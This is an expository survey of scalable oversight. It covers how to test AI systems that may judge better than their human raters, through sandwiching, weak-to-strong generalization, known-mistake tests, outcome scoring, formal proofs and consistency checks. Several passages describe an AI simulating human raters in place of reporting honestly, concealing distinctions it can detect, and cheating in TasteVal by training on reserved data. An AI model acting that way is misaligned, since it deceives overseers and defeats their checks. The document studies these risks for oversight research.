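| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The models looked much better than human raters at judging explanations, but there were no lasting differences between teachers in the models' scores. Hardy suggests that the models had picked up speech patterns that often accompany high scores but have little to do with the quality of the explanation. This problem could not have been detected from the models' correlation of 0.46 alone, because an excellent judge could have had the same correlation. If two raters correlate at 0.27, even a perfect judge would correlate with one of them at only about 0.52.

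Another check correlated human scores for one lesson with model scores for a different lesson by the same teacher, and corrected for noise. Scores for the same lesson might agree because the rater and the model both responded to the same irrelevant feature of it. The models did as well as humans when scoring mathematical language and responses to students' errors, but worse when scoring explanations. The result for students' reasoning was unclear.

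Some of the apparent advantage therefore remained. Hardy estimates that on some aspects, one person observing two lessons with the help of three models could produce ratings as dependable as those of two people observing five lessons each, with 80% less human work. Hardy nevertheless advises against using the models in practice, even with human supervision. On another aspect, where human raters agreed least, all the models were biased against Black teachers.

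These checks still rely on human scores, so they cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. Hardy warns that the models would reproduce any such bias. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue more generally that educational researchers rely too heavily on agreement between raters, and should also ask whether labels help improve students' learning.

### What a less discerning evaluator can establish

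Even a perfectly careful rater can't test for a distinction they don't notice. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this point. It describes each judge by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the judge can't tell apart. In this theory, an AI is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can.

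Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions to a problem, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator shows the AI a solution and reads only the final answer of the reply, so it accepts any solution with the same final answer as the one shown.

An AI that also reads the reasoning can pass by always replying with a valid solution that has the right final answer. An AI that ignores the reasoning can give the same replies, so the evaluator cannot tell which AI notices flawed reasoning. By contrast, an AI that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in that one has an 8 where the other has a 3. The evaluator expects a different reply to each, so the AI fails at least one.

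The general proof follows the same steps. An AI that makes every distinction its evaluator makes can work out which group the evaluator would put an input in, and reply as if it knew nothing more. An AI that cannot tell two inputs apart must reply to both in the same way, so it fails if no single reply is acceptable for both. Passing therefore shows that the AI makes all of the evaluator's distinctions, but does not rule out that it makes others.

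The result depends on several conditions:

- To pass as the evaluator's equal, the AI must know which distinctions the evaluator draws and be able to produce suitable replies. An acceptable reply must also exist for every input. The theorem shows that such an AI can pass, not that it will try to.
- To expose a less sharp AI, the evaluator must test both inputs in a pair that the AI confuses. Testing every input guarantees this but is rarely practical.
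- The AI's reply must depend only on the current input, with no memory of earlier ones. If the AI replies at random, it may pass both tests of a confused pair by luck, with a probability of at most 1/4. If the evaluator tests each input m times, the probability falls to at most 1/4ᵐ.

The theory concerns which differences an AI can detect, but an AI can detect a difference and still misjudge it. A program that returned each solution unchanged would pass Mahran's test despite having no mathematical ability. Similarly, high agreement with raters who check only final answers is no evidence that an AI can judge reasoning.

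A second evaluator who reads the reasoning would let a cooperative AI show that it notices flaws. But an AI that noticed the flaws and kept replying as before would still look exactly like one that missed them. Mahran connects this with the human simulator, whose answers also match an honest reporter's wherever people can check them.

### Testing with known mistakes

To separate copying from competence, researchers need items on which the correct answer differs from the answer most raters give. They can build such a test from items the raters have already judged:

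1. Establish the correct answer by a method that does not depend on those raters, such as counting, calculation or a specialist examination.
2. Keep items on which most raters gave the same wrong answer.
3. Add items of similar difficulty on which most raters were right.
4. Keep all these items out of the AI's training data, and don't show the AI the raters' verdicts.
5. Count how often the AI gives the correct answer, the raters' usual wrong answer or some other wrong answer.

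If an AI is right on 95% of the comparison items but only 55% of the known-mistake items, that suggests it shares the raters' mistakes. When the questions have several possible answers, an AI that had copied the raters would also mostly choose the same wrong answers as they did, while one that had simply found the items hard would spread its errors over several wrong answers.

An AI may repeat its raters' mistake without having learned it from their labels, for example because the question's wording is misleading. To find out whether the labels caused the mistake, researchers can train one version of the AI on the raters' labels and another on correct labels. If only the first version repeats the raters' errors, it probably learned them from the labels. Researchers can also ask the AI separately what is correct and what most raters would answer. An AI that answers both questions correctly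 can predict the raters' mistake without adopting it.

Existing studies contain items that could help distinguish an AI that judges well from one that copies its raters' mistakes. Xu and colleagues could count the shapes in pictures their raters had mislabelled, and their vision models, which had not learned from the raters, were often or always right on those pictures. In the study of eye disease, retinal specialists disagreed with the general ophthalmologists' majority vote on 193 photographs. An AI trained on the ophthalmologists' grades should agree with the specialists on these photographs if it judges well, and with the ophthalmologists if it has copied their mistakes.

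Christiano and colleagues explain why even a perfect score would not rule out a human simulator. They imagine one person tampering with the vault in a way that fools another, and then labeling what really happened. A reporter that simulated the person who was fooled would answer questions about these cases incorrectly. But a reporter that simulated a better-informed person, who checked for every trick people know of, could answer them all correctly. It would still fail when the AI used a trick that no person understood.

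The limit applies to every known-mistake test, because researchers can include an error only after someone has discovered it. An AI that had learned to predict the retinal specialists' judgments would pass the test on all 193 photographs and still repeat any mistake that the specialists share.

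## Sandwiching experiments when no expert stands above the model

Sandwiching experiments test whether people can supervise an AI that is better at a task than they are. They rely on an expert who is better than the AI to score the result. Once the AI overtakes the expert, supervision that reproduces the expert's mistakes can score higher than supervision that corrects them. Researchers can still run similar experiments by handicapping the supervisor or by using tasks with known answers, but it is uncertain how far the results apply to an AI that no expert can match.

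### The design

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, began with the language model GPT-3, which had processed a great deal of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. The proposed experiment has four steps:

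1. Researchers choose a task at which the model could do better than one group of people but not as well as a second, more expert group.
2. The experts train a copy of the model with demonstrations and feedback. Its performance becomes the target.
3. The non-experts try to get equally good performance from the model without the experts' help. They may ask the model to explain itself, or divide the problem among many people.
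4. The researchers compare the result with the target.

For example, people who speak only English and have a dictionary might try to train a French translator as well as bilingual people could. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed with a reader that the non-experts' training process should completely exclude the experts and their data.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then score it, and in the outer loop the researchers use those scores to improve the supervision method. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, so that it would still work without experts to consult.

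### Chatting with a more capable model

Bowman and colleagues also ran the first simple version of the experiment. Participants answered four-choice questions from MMLU, the test of specialised knowledge, and from QuALITY, a set of questions on short stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough to read the whole story. They could question a chatbot however they liked, and later answered a different set of questions without it.

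| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because, working alone, these two scored 84% and 89%, well above the model, and so did not count as non-experts. No experts took part. Bowman and colleagues scored responses against answer keys and took the expert figures from earlier papers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if they were supervising an AI on questions that people can't answer.

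Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants may have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole MMLU result. People who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest would get about 57% right, as the participants did. If they accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, below the observed 76.8%, so the participants probably did some useful checking on that task. Several asked the model for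 a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

Combining knowledge in this way helps only while people know things the model doesn't. As the model learns what its supervisors know, their contribution shrinks towards zero, even if they follow the same method.

### Debate and deference

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. Recchia and colleagues report that judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser in earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. But those advisers argued for the correct answer only half the time, so judges gained nothing by deferring to them. An AI that is more accurate than its judge is usually right, so the judge is tempted to defer to it and would find it hard to do better by other means.

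Recchia and colleagues therefore used a chatbot that was usually right. They gave each of 192 participants four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The chatbot's answers, which they had recorded beforehand, were correct on three of the four. Participants made a guess, talked to the chatbot and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

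Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the chatbot's recorded answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference overall. The arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

A supervisor can improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time only by being more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, because the AI gives three times as many right answers as wrong ones. In this experiment, participants reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong (37.5%). Their overall accuracy implies that they went wrong on about 18% of the questions that it had got right. The ratio was therefore about two to one, so participants could partly tell wrong answers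 from right ones, but not well enough to improve on the chatbot. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a supervisor would need a ratio above 19 to one.

Even the 72 successes overstate the participants' skill. In 20 of them, the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards. In 40 others, participants caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both.

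In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73% on average, and two of them did better than any of the 106 people who had seen one.

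After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually came with some true supporting claims, and confirming these may have made the conclusion seem true as well. However, experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help, so a better list might have produced a different result.

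### When the model passes the expert

Because the researchers had reliable correct answers, these experiments could reveal that people were deferring to wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision a model can receive. The bound no longer holds once non-experts working with the model can be right where the experts are wrong.

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 true-or-false questions and gets 900 right. Non-experts then answer the same questions with help from a stronger model, using two methods of supervision, and the researchers score their answers against the expert's.

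| | Right on the 900 the expert got right | Right on the 100 the expert got wrong | True accuracy | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 880 | 80 | 96% | 90% |
| Method B | 880 | 10 | 89% | 97% |

The methods do equally well on the questions the expert gets right. On the 100 questions the expert gets wrong, method A loses a mark each time it leads people to a better answer than the expert's, and method B gains one each time it repeats the expert's mistake. Scoring against the expert's answers therefore ranks method B above method A, although method A is seven points more accurate.

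The outer loop makes this worse, because researchers who repeat the experiment and keep whatever scores well would choose method B and then look for variations that score higher. After many rounds, they could have a method that is very good at leading non-experts to the expert's mistakes. Cotra's original version has the same weakness, because a model trained by the experts can learn their mistakes, which then become part of the target.

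The problem grows gradually as the expert's lead over the model shrinks. A limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for two-answer questions implies that an expert who is right 98% of the time will correctly rank any two methods that differ by more than four points. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the difference must exceed 20 points to guarantee a correct ranking. Errors in the expert's answer key can therefore distort close comparisons even while the expert is ahead of the model.

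An expert who reads the non-experts' reasoning, instead of only comparing answers, might recognise that the non-experts' answer is better, which would restore some of the marks method A lost. But the expert would then be judging arguments from a system with more knowledge, like the participants in the debate experiment, and may accept a persuasive mistake.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human non-expert with a small AI model. At OpenAI, they trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

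PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the student's, and C is the ceiling, the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. The PGR was usually about 10% when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

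A student can beat its supervisor because its initial training on large amounts of text has already taught it much of what the task requires. The weak labels then mainly show it which task to do. But training also rewards the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues found that students did copy them. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the errors. When the size gap between student and supervisor was largest, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

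One remedy rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had learned from. The remedy didn't help on every task, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

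Later work has tried to explain which mistakes a student inherits. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed simple mathematical models and found several ways a student can improve on its teacher. If the teacher has fitted the noise in its own data too closely, a student with stronger constraints can smooth some of it out. A student can also learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and use its broader initial training for parts that the teacher cannot capture. Goel and colleagues likewise studied the role of complementary knowledge in this gain, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They asked how a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. This can happen if each has knowledge the other lacks.

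In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that a supervisor's own accuracy can be a poor guide to its value as a teacher. They consider students that learn by a linear rule and can represent only certain patterns. Such a student inherits the supervisor's errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in another.

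They also prove that researchers cannot always detect this without correct answers. In another example, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in two possible worlds, and only the correct answers differ. Training increases the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Unlimited unlabelled data would not reveal which world is the real one. A modest number of correct labels can, because the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between, not on the size of the student. The results don't carry over directly to large language models, whose training is not linear.

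Some researchers already use weak-to-strong training where good labels are scarce. *DC-W2S* (2026), for example, selects the most useful examples from imperfectly labelled biological reasoning and trains a stronger model on them.

### Reference errors and the performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score all three models. On a task where the AI outperforms every expert, researchers would have no fully reliable answers for any of these steps. But errors in the scoring labels do not always matter.

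Suppose the true accuracies are 0.60 for the weak supervisor, 0.75 for the student and 0.90 for the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.15/0.30, or 50%. The researchers score all three models on two-answer questions with reference labels that are right 85% of the time. If the labels' errors are independent of the models' errors, a model with true accuracy p scores 0.15 + 0.7p. The three scores are then 0.57, 0.675 and 0.78, and the PGR is 0.105/0.21, still 50%.

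This works for any label accuracy above one half. Subtracting one score from another removes the constant 0.15, and the factor 0.7 cancels between the numerator and the denominator. But label errors reduce every difference by 30%, so researchers need about twice as many questions to measure the PGR as precisely as with perfect labels.

Shared errors do not cancel. Let e be the share of questions that the labels get wrong, and x the share on which the labels are wrong and the model is right. The model matches the labels when both are right, on a share p − x, and when both are wrong, on a share e − x. Its score is therefore

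p + e − 2x

A model that repeats the labels' errors has a small x and a high score. In the example, where e is 0.15, x is 0.1125 for the student and 0.135 for the ceiling if errors are independent. The table shows what happens if one of them shares more of the labels' errors while its true accuracy stays the same.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 50% |
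| Score, all errors independent | 0.57 | 0.675 | 0.78 | 50% |
| Score, student shares more errors (x = 0.075) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 86% |
| Score, ceiling shares more errors (x = 0.09) | 0.57 | 0.675 | 0.87 | 35% |

The student could share the labels' errors if its supervisor learned from the same kind of people who wrote the labels, and the ceiling model could share them because it trains on such labels directly. Both are possible in the ChatGPT task, where the "correct" answer is whichever response a human rater preferred. If raters tend to prefer confident or flattering answers, a ceiling model that has learned this preference scores higher for it, while a student that judges better scores lower. The low PGR on that task may therefore partly reflect errors in the labels, though Burns and colleagues' figures can't show whether it does.

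### Designs that remain

Researchers can keep a reliable scorer by weakening the supervisor. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving people who could solve a problem too little time, or withholding some of the facts. The five-minute limit on QuALITY did this, since people who read the whole story can answer nearly all the questions. Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor instead of a person. These handicaps create the necessary gap between supervisor and model without requiring a model that is better than everyone. They do not improve the scorer, so it may still be unable to judge the most capable models.

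Experimenters can also give the scorer information that the supervisor or the model lacks. For example, the supervisor might read only a summary of a report while the scorer has the full text. The scorer's advantage then comes from access to the text, not from skill, so it can remain even if the model is the better reader, provided the text plainly settles the question. If the answer depends on interpretation, a more skilled model may again be right where the scorer is wrong.

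*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used hidden information of this kind. In its tests, a user with no software training asks a model to plan a website. The system breaks the plan into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may reply "don't care" or "don't know". The scorer has a detailed list of what the user wants and counts how many of those requirements the finished plan meets. The model never sees this list.

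Compared with ordinary conversation, this raised the score from 50% to 67% with GPT-5, from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But language models played both the user and the expert scorer in these 37 cases. One real non-expert worked through ten cases, and the score also rose as that person answered more questions. Human judges scored only some of the finished websites. To support their use of an AI scorer, Zhou and colleagues report that three language models agreed with one another on 87 to 90% of verdicts, but this agreement would not reveal a mistake common to all three.

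A scorer with such a list does not need to know more about software than the model, but the experiment then measures only whether the model has understood the user's wishes. If a wish were unsafe or unworkable, a plan that followed it would score higher than one that corrected it.

Researchers can avoid that problem by building tasks whose answers they already know. They can plant a bug in a working program, or generate a picture with a known number of blue shapes, and ask non-experts to supervise a model that looks for the bug or counts the shapes. The answer stays correct however capable the model becomes, and nobody has to outperform the model. Researchers could also score some tasks by real outcomes. However, they can plant only errors that someone has thought of.

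### Extrapolating beyond every expert

Cotra thinks researchers could do most of the work while experts still outperform the model. If the same tools help people at several skill levels supervise a model in several fields, Cotra sees no particular reason for the tools to stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. The argument assumes that nobody built the experts' knowledge into the tools, because tools that relied on it would lose their advantage once the model overtook the experts.

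Cotra also suggests ways of testing this for a model that is better than everyone at its task, such as picking stocks. Leading analysts could train one copy and ordinary people another, with both groups using the best available assistance. If the assistance works, the trainers' expertise should hardly matter and the two copies should behave alike. Similar behaviour would be encouraging, but it could also result from both groups accepting the same mistakes from the same AI assistant. Another suggestion is to study the model's internal workings. Researchers could practise on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, and see whether their findings teach professional players anything new.

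Some of Burns and colleagues' results support this optimism. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to do so. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be too easy. Their strong models had not learned to imitate small models, whereas a future AI trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Their models' initial training data also included human-level answers to many of the tasks, but nobody will have written down answers that are beyond every expert. In a partial test of the second concern, they used an image model trained without category labels, and it still performed much better than its weak supervisor.

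The experiments with people give less reason for optimism. Participants improved on the model mainly by supplying knowledge it lacked or noticing when it contradicted itself, and a more capable model would give them fewer chances to do either. Recchia and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues' finding that judges agreed more often with a stronger AI adviser, which made them less accurate when the adviser argued for a wrong answer as often as a right one.

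Another commenter on Cotra's post compares the problem to a business owner who knows no law getting a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. People have faced this situation for centuries, yet the commenter thinks an owner who was also a lawyer would still usually get a much better contract. Cotra accepts that results can look good to people without being good, but expects attempts at sandwiching to help researchers find out what to do about it.

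Cotra's argument is most convincing when the model is only slightly better than the best experts, and it depends on how a method performs as the gap between supervisor and model widens. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, with the supervisor held fixed, stronger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. Training through a chain of intermediate models largely prevented the decline in chess, but brought only small gains on language tasks and none in predicting human preferences.

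## Checking an AI by results, consistency and partial knowledge

When an AI judges better than its raters, people can test it without comparing its verdicts with their own. They can wait to see whether its judgements turn out well, have a computer check its proofs, look for contradictions among its answers, or ask specialists to rule out wrong answers. Each method suits only some tasks. Results are the most direct evidence but can be slow, expensive or rare.

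### How a novice can recognise an expert

In philosophy, Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how someone who knows little about a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Scientists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, as raters do when they test an AI by agreement, but a novice has no opinions on the subject worth comparing. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, also describes it as extremely unpromising for novices to settle the issue themselves, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

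Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use instead:

- **The experts' arguments.** A novice usually can't assess technical claims, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. A polished debater can still look better informed than they are.
- **Agreement from other experts.** This helps only if the others did not simply adopt the first expert's opinion.
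- **Ratings and credentials.** These also rest on agreement, because the assessors approve people who share their methods and basic beliefs.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.
- **Track record.** The novice looks at how often each expert has been right before.

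Goldman states exactly when agreement from another expert counts. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's loyal follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1, and a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. The panel of nine AI judges had a milder form of the same problem, since it was worth about two independent votes.

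Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check past answers even though they lack the expert's knowledge, because a question that is too hard for them at one time can be easy later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see the answer. Similarly, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. When a question has thousands of possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

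A few proven experts can then train and assess others, so novices can trust people whose own records are unknown. But they often can't find a track record when they need one. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

Track record has another advantage as a test of an AI, because neither persuasion nor a shared mistake can change whether a predicted event, such as an eclipse, happens. A persuasive AI can win an argument while being wrong, and agreement and credentials can both reflect a mistake that a whole field shares.

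### Scoring by results

To score an AI by results, researchers need its judgements and a later event or measurement that shows how good each one was. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for the choice of experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted their outcomes, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The final score came from test data hidden from the AI under test.

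Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding AI. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. They compared how much computing the AI and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If an AI needs 20 hours of computing to match the best expert's score from 40, it has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but the advantage could be small. The interval is wide mainly because there were few tasks and the multiplier varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its multiplier is based on seven.

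TASTE, another test of research judgement, scores models against experts' preferences, but here nobody had to judge whether an experiment looked sensible. This matters because the models worked differently from the experts. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. A rater could reasonably mark it down for that, but its multiplier was about 1.7. The interval around that figure was too wide to show that it beat the experts.

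The result is evidence only about what Jaffe and Sherburn scored. They chose problems with quick, clear scores and did not test whether the AI could choose a problem worth solving. On four tasks, they also ran a version in which they withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

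An AI can also raise its score by breaking the rules. In this study, it most often did so by training on data reserved for checking progress. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 searched every run for violations, and people confirmed the ones it flagged. It flagged none in the official submissions of the leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself, but people would not have seen any cheating it missed.

Results vary by chance too, which limits how well even a perfect judge can score. In a related study, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and re-ran 24 of them nine times each to measure the random variation. Someone who knew each experiment's true average score would still have had an error of at least 0.21 on their scale, where predicting the previous score again gave an error of 0.61. This limit is like the agreement ceiling, but it comes from chance in the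 experiments instead of raters' mistakes.

### Results that take years

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, are a clear but slow measure of error in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and the AI marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

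| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers showed what they had set out to show, that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support. They did not show that it was lower, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. Because the trial tested radiologists with AI support, it can't show how accurate the AI would be alone.

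The share of cancers found at screening did rise significantly. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. There were 76 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later and others might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these groups.

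The trial also shows why researchers can't score every AI this way. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. By then, developers may have replaced the AI with a newer version that the trial did not test.

Checking by results is even harder when errors are rare. If the true rates were those in the table, a trial would need about 600,000 women, almost six times as many as took part in MASAI, for the expected difference in interval cancers to be twice its standard error. Even when results arrive quickly, a human standard for comparison can be expensive. Each expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including pay, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5.

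### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an AI's answer directly. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps and basic axioms.

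The proof ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to reach the same conclusion independently, or read the proof line by line and agree with it. Whether a formal proof is accepted depends on the checking program, which applies the same rules to a proof by a student as to one by an AI that is better at mathematics than anyone alive.

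Formal proof checking needs a precise statement of the claim and a complete proof in a formal language. It certifies that the statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means and that the proof adds no assumptions. For a famous conjecture, this is far less work than reading the proof.

For other tasks, writing the right statement can be the hard part. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list, but the programmer's only requirement is that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a computer could prove that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

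The method therefore works where people can state exactly what a correct answer is and a computer can check it. This includes theorems, programs with a full formal specification, and problems whose solutions are easy to confirm, such as factoring a large number, where the check is to multiply the factors. Ordinary software tests give a weaker guarantee because they try only some inputs. They can also reject good programs, as OpenAI found when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified. Good translations and correct X-ray readings have no comparable formal definition. A missing proof is also weak evidence against an AI's claim, because the AI may be right without being able to prove it.

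### Consistency

People can sometimes see that two answers conflict without knowing which is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. The tester needs several related questions and a rule that the correct answers must obey. For example, the probability that Argentina wins the World Cup can't be higher than the probability that it survives the group stage. If an AI's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which takes adjudication or other evidence.

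Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who should win. Yet when they did this to 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The rating should also stay almost the same after the program's own recommended move, but it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of 400,000 positions. In one of these, the program's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% before the recommended move to 0% after it.

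Even a novice can recognise these errors, but nobody could have found them by comparing the program's ratings with a human player's. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they searched deliberately for positions that would cause them as when they used random positions.

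They also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
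| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

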